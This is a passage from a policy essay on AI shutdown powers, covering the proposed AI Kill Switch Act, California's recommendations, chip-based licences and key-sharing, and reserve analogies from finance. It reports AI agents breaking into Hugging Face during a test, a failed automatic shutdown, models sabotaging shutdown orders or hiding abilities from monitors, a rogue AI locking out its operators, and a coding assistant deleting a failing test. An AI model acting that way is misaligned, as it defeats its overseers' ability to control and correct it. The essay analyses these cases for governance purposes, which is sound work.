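The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

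The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud market prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others over the internet, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new company that had built a powerful model but not yet sold access to it would not be covered. The bill requires the secretary of homeland security to update the definitions by rule every year, which could close such gaps.

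Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less compute, or disabling one of its abilities. The list does not include stopping training, so it is unclear whether an order could apply to a training run like the one OpenAI abandoned in September.

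The secretary could order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents would include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or concealing an ability or action from a monitoring system. Unintended behaviour would count if it killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of economic damage. The bill also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

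Deaths and damage are the kind of visible trigger that Schelling recommended, but people can count them only after the disaster has happened. Loss of control could trigger an order much earlier, but that criterion is very broad. A secretary who wanted to act could usually find a reason, because even a programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code is arguably pursuing an unintended goal.

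The triggers are oddly narrow in other ways. They exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the Hugging Face break-in because it began as a test. The exclusion probably ends when a model escapes, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but a developer's lawyers could argue otherwise. The flaw behind the June order probably would not have qualified, because the triggers do not cover a weakness that has not yet led to an incident.

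A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had finished. The department would then check with audits or inspections and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Anthropic would have had a clearer route of appeal under these rules than it had in June.

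A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, $20 million would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. OpenAI's compute in 2025 corresponded to about $52 million of revenue a day, so OpenAI could have paid the fine and kept more than half of that revenue. A developer close to a decisive lead would have even more reason to pay. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and the court's ruling would be harder to ignore.

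The bill's biggest weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown mechanism before an emergency. It also excuses a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose automatic shutdown failed during an incident, as OpenAI's did in September, could owe nothing if it fixed the defect in time. The nonpublic information companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so the public might never learn of the failure, and the law could easily give people false reassurance.

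### The government decides and the developer acts

Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the US government could order a shutdown, but the developer would carry it out with its own equipment. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security would get no access to developers' servers and no universal switch.

This arrangement should work when a cooperative company has an accident. It is less useful against a company that wants to keep operating, and fails if the company has lost control of its own machines. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Those people already want to shut it down but can't, so a government order would not help them.

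A cloud company could still cut the power, but the bill might not let the government order it to. The company is probably a covered entity itself if it sells access to the model through its own service and earns enough from it, but probably not if it only rents out machines, as SpaceX does to Anthropic.

The government could instead hold a shutdown switch. That would solve the problem of developers who refuse to shut down a model, but it would also give hackers a single target from which to disable every major model, and give officials a powerful way to pressure companies they disliked. Williamson's concern about hostage-holders who look for an excuse applies strongly here. Perez recommends something in between. Developers would have to keep their models stoppable at several points, and the government would have emergency power over the infrastructure those models run on. Officials could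 then go to the cloud company when the developer could not or would not act, without a permanent connection to anyone's servers.

### California's proposal

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024. He revived the idea on 18 September 2026 in an executive order on AI safety (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked a group of experts to consider a shutdown mechanism but did not require one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

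The state published its recommendations in November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include emergency shutdown authority and "verified risk-containment protocols". Companies would prepare these protocols with their cloud providers and would have to be able to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

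The developer would have first responsibility for containing its system. California would step in only if the developer could not or would not, as Saxena explains in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the state's emergency services office would investigate after every order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

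| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When officials could act | After a listed kind of incident | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Tests before an emergency | No requirement | Regular tests by independent experts |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
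| Effect of a challenge | The order stands while the secretary reconsiders | The order stands unless a court suspends it |
| When the order ends | Not specified | When the imminent danger has passed |

California's plan is better on testing and speed, but its trigger is harder to apply because officials would have to predict a catastrophe instead of confirming that a listed event had happened. Under pressure from a large employer, they might decide the evidence was too weak. The plan would be stronger if it included a presumption that danger is imminent after any of a few visible events, such as a failed shutdown or a model running on machines its developer did not choose.

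Newsom wanted the legislature to pass the new rules within 30 days, before he leaves office, but that now looks unlikely. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) reports that the old session ended on 30 November and that the new legislature will meet for about two hours on 7 December, then recess until 4 January. Newsom plans another executive order so that agencies can begin preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

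The UK government rejected an amendment on shutting down data centres. The advantage of such a power is that a data centre's operator can cut the electricity without the AI developer's help. But every other customer in the building would also go offline, and British officials could not shut down a data centre in Virginia. The power also would not make British users less dependent on decisions made abroad. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that the American order in June cut them off from Fable and Mythos without warning.

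### What stopped AI systems in the past

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop the questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez excluded the cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

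Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80 percent. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies intervened 58 times, courts intervened 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off 34 times. Built-in technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the remaining 32.

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody could carry it out. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of those cases, and technology in 126.

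Most of these cases involved things like deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, which limits the support the figures seem to give for new government powers. The pattern reverses for agents. In 30 of the 35 agent cases where a stop was possible but absent, the technology was missing. Even these are an imperfect guide to frontier models, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. If the pattern holds for frontier models, the duty to build a working shutdown mechanism matters more than the authority to order its use, and the lack of testing in the Kill Switch Act is a more serious flaw.

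The classification is also uncertain. The two language models agreed about 80 percent of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been possible. Perez checked 24 cases where they agreed and corrected five. The split between legal and technical gaps could shift somewhat, but it is lopsided enough that the overall pattern would probably hold.

An outside party with the power to stop a system may fail to use it. Across the whole sample, someone could have stopped the system in 580 cases but did so in only 238, or 41 percent, which is too low to keep the careless developer out in the signalling example. The real rate is probably higher, because an incident that someone stops before it does any harm may never reach the database. Still, people often fail to use even a simple switch. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator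 in a Massachusetts station. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

### Copies, and people who depend on the model

A developer can usually stop a model that runs only on its own accounts, even if several cloud companies own the machines. Once someone has copied the weights, a shutdown order to the developer has no effect on the copy. Thieves will ignore the order, and a developer can't recall weights it has published. The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider how a company makes its weights available when deciding which systems to cover, but it includes no method for shutting down a public copy. California's report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

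Agents further complicate shutdowns because they start programs and use accounts on other people's systems. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and 700 of them joined the attack. Turning off a model stops it from giving new instructions, but programs it has already installed elsewhere may keep running. Investigators would need to find these programs, which is one reason to preserve the agents' records during a shutdown.

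A shutdown can also be dangerous. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec responded to a fire on a parked freight train by shutting off the locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A hospital or electricity company could depend on an AI model in similarly hidden ways.

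The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider this risk and suggests moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version may have the same flaw, and a different company's model may not work with the customer's software. Customers would need to practise switching before an emergency, which the bill doesn't require them to do.

Officials also need to know when they may turn a model back on. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and specified the repairs each aircraft needed before letting it fly again in November 2020. The Kill Switch Act sets no comparable conditions for restarting a model. Without them, a model might stay offline long after the company has fixed the problem, or return because of political pressure before the company has fixed anything.

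### Who would know when to act?

The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it can be to connect an attack with the model responsible. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but did not know where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. If OpenAI had then used the full 15 days that the Kill Switch Act allows for a report, the government might not have heard until 19 days after the attack. California's 48-hour deadline would have cut this to about six days.

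People inside the companies could notice sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier developers, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the idea the same day. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These evaluators also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

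None of these evaluators can stop a model, but they can observe and report, so they could supply the evidence that a government with shutdown powers would need. A published report is a slow way to raise an alarm, though, and the Kill Switch Act gives evaluators no direct way to alert the secretary. Congress could add one by requiring developers to let embedded evaluators report a covered incident to the government immediately and without redactions. California's plan already moves in this direction, since it would require licensed auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings.

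There are good reasons to keep the evaluator and the decision-maker separate. Employees may talk less openly to someone who can shut down their project, and an evaluator with that power might hesitate to use it because a false alarm could cost billions. Separate evaluators still aren't fully independent, because they need the companies' permission to be there. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's experts suggested that officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove part of that pressure.

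### The argument over the bill

The sponsors argue that no law currently requires developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working way to shut them down. Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop a rogue model, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report on his website. Some people in the industry share the concern. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brakes, as Euro.cz reported in *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač" pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*. His complaint supports requiring a way to stop AI systems, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to use it.

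Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switches, what they would shut off, and when this would be justified. The first criticism is too harsh on the Kill Switch Act, which names the official who would decide and the officials that person must consult. The other two are fair, because the bill leaves doubt about training runs and public copies, and its definition of lost control could cover either a catastrophe or an ordinary software bug.

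These faults are reasons to rewrite the bill, and Congress will have to start again anyway. Lieu said in August that the bill needed to pass this year (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026, also on his website). Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The AI Emergency Button Act, a separate proposal, has not become law either.

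In preparation for the next Congress, three other members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that this phrase calls for a judgement and does not specify any measurement. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), he will have a Senate majority behind him in January. That majority may still pass neither a pause nor an emergency power if it is divided between them.

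## Commitments built into chips

Officials and cloud companies can threaten a shutdown and then back down, and developers know this. Some engineers therefore want to build the commitment into the chips, so that nobody has to decide whether to follow through. Schelling's example of a time lock on a bank vault similarly takes the decision away from the bank's staff.

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. They had in mind rival states, which may be unable to agree on an inspector they both trust, but the same device could bind rival companies.

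### How a chip could hold a promise

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could measure and block the AI chip's activity. It would enforce rules such as a ban on training runs that use more than a stated amount of computation. Because large runs use thousands of chips, the guarantee processors would exchange signed records to add up the computation used.

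The developer also has to prove to others that the rules are in place. Each guarantee processor would hold a private key, a secret number that never leaves the enclosure, and use it to sign a statement of its current rules and their expiry date. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the statement came from that device and had not been altered, without the developer having to reveal its code, data or weights. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would cause the private key to be erased, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

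Normally a chip's owner could change the rules built into it. To make a credible commitment, the owner would install rules that nobody, including the owner, could remove before a set date. The commitment would then not depend on an outside holder's willingness to act.

The rules can only cover what the processor can measure. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for software vulnerabilities, where the device cannot detect whether the user wants to fix or exploit them. The amount of computation is easier to measure, but a developer with better training methods could stay under a compute limit and still build a dangerous model.

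### Two rivals and a 12-month commitment

Suppose two developers, A and B, each own 100,000 of these chips, and each fears that the other will start a dangerous training run. On 1 January both install a rule, fixed for 12 months, against runs above a certain size. They agree to renew it for the next calendar year by 1 October, three months before it expires.

If B does not renew, A finds out on 1 October, but B's chips keep enforcing the rule until the end of December. A can use those three months to negotiate, alert a government or prepare its own run, which it could start on the same day as B. If both renew, the rule will last another 15 months, and neither can leave it without giving at least three months' warning. This partly answers Anthropic's worry that competitors would carry on if it paused.

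How much the warning helps depends on how far ahead B can get. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two states deciding whether to leave an agreement and race for dominance. It concludes that staying could be rational if leaving first gave a state no more than a 75 percent chance of winning, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth only moderately more than the existing balance of power.

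A simplified calculation shows why the head start matters. Suppose a state values the existing balance at 1, winning at 1.5, and losing or catastrophe at 0. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a 75 percent chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, barely more than staying. If the warning cuts the state's chance of winning to 60 percent, leaving is worth only 0.81.

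B could make the warning less useful by preparing in secret. It might spend the whole year writing code, collecting data and testing ideas on small runs, and A might be unable to catch up in three months. A longer notice period would give A more time, but it would also bind both developers to the rule for longer if the rule turned out to be a mistake.

Renewing first is also risky. If A renews and B then declines, A's chips will still enforce the rule for a year after B's stop. Petrie and colleagues say it is hard to program a device to make its commitment conditional on someone else's, but the developers could take turns. A might renew 10,000 chips, then B 10,000, and so on for ten rounds. If B stopped partway through, A would have committed at most 10,000 chips more than B, or a tenth of its fleet.

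### Licences that expire

A binding commitment covers only the dangers people foresaw when they wrote it. To deal with other dangers, an outside party needs a way to stop the chips at its own discretion. Petrie and colleagues argue that the only reliable remote off switch is a licence that expires. The chips work only while they have a valid licence, so the outside party can stop them by not issuing the next one. A stop message would be unreliable because the developer controls what reaches the chips and could block it.

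*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could require a licence, a signed file that allows it to do a certain amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the computation, for example in clock cycles, and the chip slows down or stops when it reaches the limit. The signature prevents the developer from forging licences. Each licence also has a serial number, so that the developer can't use it twice, and the number of a particular chip, so that the developer can't use it on other chips.

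A licence could also expire on a fixed date, which would require a secure clock in the device. The shorter the licence, the faster the outside party could act. With 30-day licences, an outside party that decided at a random moment to stop a developer would wait 15 days on average for the licence to expire. Only a licence lasting a few hours at most would have worked faster than the manual shutdown at OpenAI in September 2026. But if chips need a new licence every hour, an hour's outage at the issuer could stop all of them.

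Under an expiring licence, chips stop unless the outside holder renews it, whereas under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a model keeps running until an official orders a shutdown. Expiry would be valuable if a rogue model cut off the holder's communications. It would do less to overcome a holder's reluctance to upset a developer, because renewing would be easy and the holder might come to do it without thinking.

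Petrie and colleagues suggest letting unlicensed chips keep doing small jobs or running models that the authorities have approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while new training stopped. The authorities would have to make these permissions irrevocable to protect owners from abuse, but then they couldn't withdraw permission for a model they later found to be dangerous.

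### Any three of five key holders

*Resourced Authority*, a 2026 paper on governing AI agents, points out that whoever holds the licence-signing key has the real authority. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses dividing such authority so that chips would carry out a risky training run only if enough parties had signed their approval.

Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and any three can together renew the licence that the chips need to run. The chips stop if three organisations refuse, because the other two can't renew the licence. If renewal needed four keys, two refusals would stop the chips. If it needed only one, all five organisations would have to refuse.

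The table assumes that holders decide independently, and that each has an 80 percent chance of refusing to renew in a real emergency and a 10 percent chance of refusing in a false alarm.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance that a real emergency brings no shutdown | Chance that a false alarm causes a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 41% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7% | 8% |
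| 3 | 3 | 6% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 5 | 67% | 0.001% |

Requiring more refusals makes a wrongful shutdown less likely and a failure to act more likely. To protect owners from abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep the chips running. With five states, all five would have to refuse before the chips stopped, which is the bottom row of the table. The chips would then stop in only a third of real emergencies, too few to keep the careless developer out in the earlier signalling example.

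Three of five looks like a good compromise, but only if the holders judge independently. If they all relied on the same test results and always decided alike, the chance of a shutdown would be 80 percent in a real emergency and 10 percent in a false alarm, whichever arrangement was chosen. Five agencies of one government would therefore add little protection. A developer should also not be able to choose three holders that depend on it for money.

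Holders could also miss a renewal by accident. If each had a 5 percent chance of failing to sign in time, three or more would fail together about 0.12 percent of the time. The chance of an accidental shutdown within a year would be 1.4 percent with monthly licences and about 34 percent with daily ones. A grace period would reduce this risk, but it would also delay a deliberate shutdown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists unresponsive key holders among the problems designers have yet to solve.

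### Moving to other chips

A commitment built into chips covers only the work run on those chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work to chips without the device. They therefore think that enforcing safety rules only in the data centres that train and test models generally adds little beyond checking whether developers comply.

In the example, B could commit all of its own chips on 1 January and rent unrestricted ones the next day. A would therefore want B to declare its rented compute and the cloud companies to confirm the figures. B could still hide chips in a secret data centre, but buying and powering enough of them for a frontier training run would be expensive and hard to conceal.

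Flexible guarantees could also discourage B from leaving the commitment. The devices could release a model's weights only to other devices that enforce the same rules, so B would lose access to every model it had trained under the commitment if it moved to unrestricted chips. B could still use any weights it had copied elsewhere before the commitment began.

A worldwide limit would require inspectors to follow chips from the factory onwards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test about one in every 1,000 finished devices and take some of them apart. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one, though they would still have to notice what was wrong with it.

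### Tampering and secret flaws

A seal that reveals tampering is enough for checking what a developer has already done. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a promise about the future needs more, because a developer that no longer cares about getting caught could break the seal and start its forbidden run. The chip's enclosure therefore has to disable the chip before the developer can get past the rules.

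Manufacturers have made such enclosures for small security processors for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products on the market had the highest rating under the main certification standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. But someone had broken an older IBM device, and it was unclear whether the newer ones could resist an attack by a government. AI chips are also harder to seal because they produce a lot of heat.

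Mistakes would be expensive too. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in 100 years on average, a developer with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year.

A software flaw could be more dangerous than a weak enclosure, because an attacker might be able to exploit it on every device at once. If B found one and kept it secret, it could train whatever it liked while A's chips still enforced the rule. If B could also veto updates, it could block the repair.

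Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a one-sided escape could make binding rules unacceptable to major states. They expect an agreement that only verifies compliance to be more stable, provided verification is enough to control the danger, because each side could respond as soon as it caught the other cheating. This is a serious argument against the 12-month commitment, because a fixed term protects A from B suddenly changing its mind but also stops A from reacting quickly if B has already found a way out.

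### Nvidia's objection

The best-known case against remote controls in chips is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

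Nvidia also pointed to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read messages it encrypted. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the mere existence of government access undermined users' trust.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off, but its concern about trust is well founded. Chinese regulators have asked whether even a feature that only checks a chip's location could be a backdoor, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

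Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to verify where their exported AI chips are, say Nvidia's objection does not apply to it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly rules out kill switches, backdoors and spyware. This is a fair defence of the bill but not of expiring licences, which are kill switches.

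The designers of flexHEG reply more directly that they want to publish the whole design, so that owners and rival governments can look for hidden controls, and to keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. With a binding commitment, the owner also chooses the rules, which is quite different from the car dealer's remote control. An expiring licence, however, is uncomfortably close to the dealer's control.

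Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure still applies, because publishing the design and dividing the keys would not help if every chip had the same undiscovered flaw. Aarne and Petrie would limit the damage by putting enforcement only in specialised AI chips and always letting those chips do some basic work. Scanners and other equipment that use ordinary chips would be unaffected.

Governments might also abuse the power to license chips. If the US Commerce Department alone had issued licences for Anthropic's chips in June 2026, it could have stopped Fable and Mythos, and any research running on the same chips, without Anthropic's help. Petrie and colleagues note that a common set of rules is harder to turn against one company than a licence for each device.

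Requiring signatures from several countries would make abuse harder, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that anyone with a veto over new technology could gain enormous power. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to give another country that leverage.

### What exists in December 2026

Companies have built several parts of a flexHEG system, but no public evidence shows that anyone has built a complete one. In an April 2026 review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari concluded that flexHEG and hardware off switches still needed research and development. Ansari classed shared control of training runs as speculative and found no prototype of it.

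| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Checking where a chip is | In use |
| Proving what software a machine has loaded | Available, with limited protection against physical attack |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures a chip's power use |
| Enclosure that disables a frontier AI chip | Design, though smaller security processors have similar enclosures |
| Binding commitment for a fixed period | Design |
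| Expiring licences for AI chips | Design, though Intel sells licences that unlock features on some of its chips |
| Shared control of training runs | Concept |

Location checks have advanced furthest. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and on 30 November the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software estimates a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. This helps catch smugglers but doesn't limit what owners can do with their chips.

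Existing security features can also produce signed records of the software and data used in training. These records could help a developer prove it had kept a promise, but they couldn't stop it from running different software without the checks.

Petrie and Aarne hoped that developers could begin using flexHEG at scale by 2027. They also estimated that if the device were part of the chip itself, the new chips would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. If a manufacturer started now, the replacement would therefore be complete between 2030 and 2034. AI may speed up the design work, but at least 2.7 years of the estimate is the time new chips take to displace old ones.

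Adding the device to existing chips would be quicker. One option is to replace the network card, which handles traffic between machines, with one that can also enforce rules. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of this card in less than two years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly funded research programme to develop this kind of technology.

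Congress may soon require location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act has not passed, but several lawmakers want to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the act's requirements potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports.

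Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If only the US government issued those licences, it would have the power that shared-key designs are meant to divide.

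## Standby reserves in finance, disease control and oil drilling

No one has yet tested an emergency compute reserve in a crisis, but other fields have kept emergency reserves for years. Central bankers, aid donors and oil companies have all promised help they hoped never to provide, and economists have measured the effects of some of those promises.

### A promise to buy government bonds

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Italy or Spain might leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker currency, so they demanded higher interest to lend to either government. The higher interest made the debts harder to repay, which gave investors more reason to worry.

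On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to preserve the euro. A week later he said it might buy government bonds. On 6 September the ECB set out the terms of the programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions. The ECB put no limit on how much it could spend. It would concentrate on bonds with up to three years left to run, and if a government defaulted, the ECB would have no better claim than other lenders. A government would have to meet conditions before the ECB would buy its bonds, and no government ever asked it to do so.

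*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) estimates how much the announcements alone reduced bond yields, the annual returns that investors demand. It compares yield changes on the day of each announcement and the day after with changes on other days between January 2007 and February 2013. Other economic news might have moved yields on the same days, so it also adjusts for surprises in 151 kinds of data release, measured as the gap between the published figure and what forecasters had expected.

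| Bond | Change after 26 July (percentage points) | After 2 August | After 6 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2-year | −0.88 | −0.69 | −0.17 | −1.75 |
| Spain, 2-year | −0.99 | −0.88 | −0.21 | −2.09 |
| Italy, 10-year | −0.43 | +0.13 | −0.39 | −0.69 |
| Spain, 10-year | −0.51 | +0.27 | −0.73 | −0.97 |
| Germany, 2-year | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| France, 2-year | −0.11 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 |

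(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The two-year yields of Italy and Spain fell by about 2 percentage points without the ECB buying any bonds under the programme, while those of Germany and France barely moved. An ordinary change in the ECB's interest rate would have moved yields by similar amounts in all four countries. The falls persisted when Altavilla and colleagues extended the period after each announcement from two days to five, totalling 1.72 points for Italy and 2.78 for Spain. A 2-point fall saves a government about 2 billion euros a year on every 100 billion it borrows for two years.

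About nine-tenths of the fall in two-year yields came before the ECB published any terms. The terms could still have been important, because investors may have guessed most of them by September. Spain's ten-year yield fell most in September, so the terms may have mattered more to people lending for longer.

Using a model of the four economies, Altavilla and colleagues also estimated that, after three years, the announcements had raised output by 1.5 percent in Italy and 2 percent in Spain. These figures are much less certain than the fall in yields. The model gave roughly a one-in-five chance that output did not rise at all. It also relied on the assumption that two-year yields would have stayed about 2 points higher for three years if the ECB had said nothing, which a few days of trading cannot establish.

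Acharya, Eisert and colleagues (2019), in *Whatever It Takes*, found that the promise raised the value of the troubled governments' bonds, which strengthened the banks that owned them. But some banks were still short of capital, and they lent to struggling firms that were already their customers. A weak bank has a reason to do this because it would have to admit a loss if the firm defaulted. The firms mostly kept the money as cash and did not hire or invest more. Healthy firms in industries with many of these struggling competitors suffered, and Acharya and colleagues concluded that this slowed the recovery.

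The two studies are compatible. The model also predicted that lending would grow by 3.6 percent in Italy and 2.3 percent in Spain, but more lending does little good if much of it keeps failing firms alive. The ECB's promise calmed the bond market and gave governments and banks time to solve their other problems, but it did not make them use that time well.

The ECB never used this power, but bond prices showed what investors believed, because investors would lose money if they were wrong. They trusted the ECB even though opponents in Germany were challenging the programme in court and the European Union's highest court did not confirm that it was lawful until June 2015.

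An outside holder of emergency compute could also change people's behaviour without using it, if they believed the holder would act. But the ECB can create as many euros as it needs, whereas a compute reserve has a fixed number of chips, and its holder would have to compete for more in a crisis. Reassuring investors in 2012 made Italy and Spain safer because fear was part of the danger, but a dangerous model would be no safer if the public were reassured.

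### Insurance against pandemics

The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because donors had been slow to pay for the fight against Ebola in West Africa two years earlier. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites World Health Organization estimates that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month. The figure was $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

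The facility combined a "cash window" of donors' money, which a steering body could spend at its discretion, with insurance worth up to $425 million for the world's poorest countries. In July 2017 the World Bank sold investors $320 million of three-year bonds and arranged similar contracts worth $105 million with insurers. If a qualifying epidemic broke out, the investors would lose some or all of their money and the countries would receive it. To compensate for this risk, the World Bank paid 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate on the safer bonds and 11.1 on the riskier ones (World Bank, 2017).

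Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). That is about 8.4 percent of the cover each year, close to the 10 percent fee assumed earlier for the right to displace a cloud company's customers. The bonds had a clear advantage over such a right because the investors handed over their money at the start and so could not refuse to pay when the emergency came.

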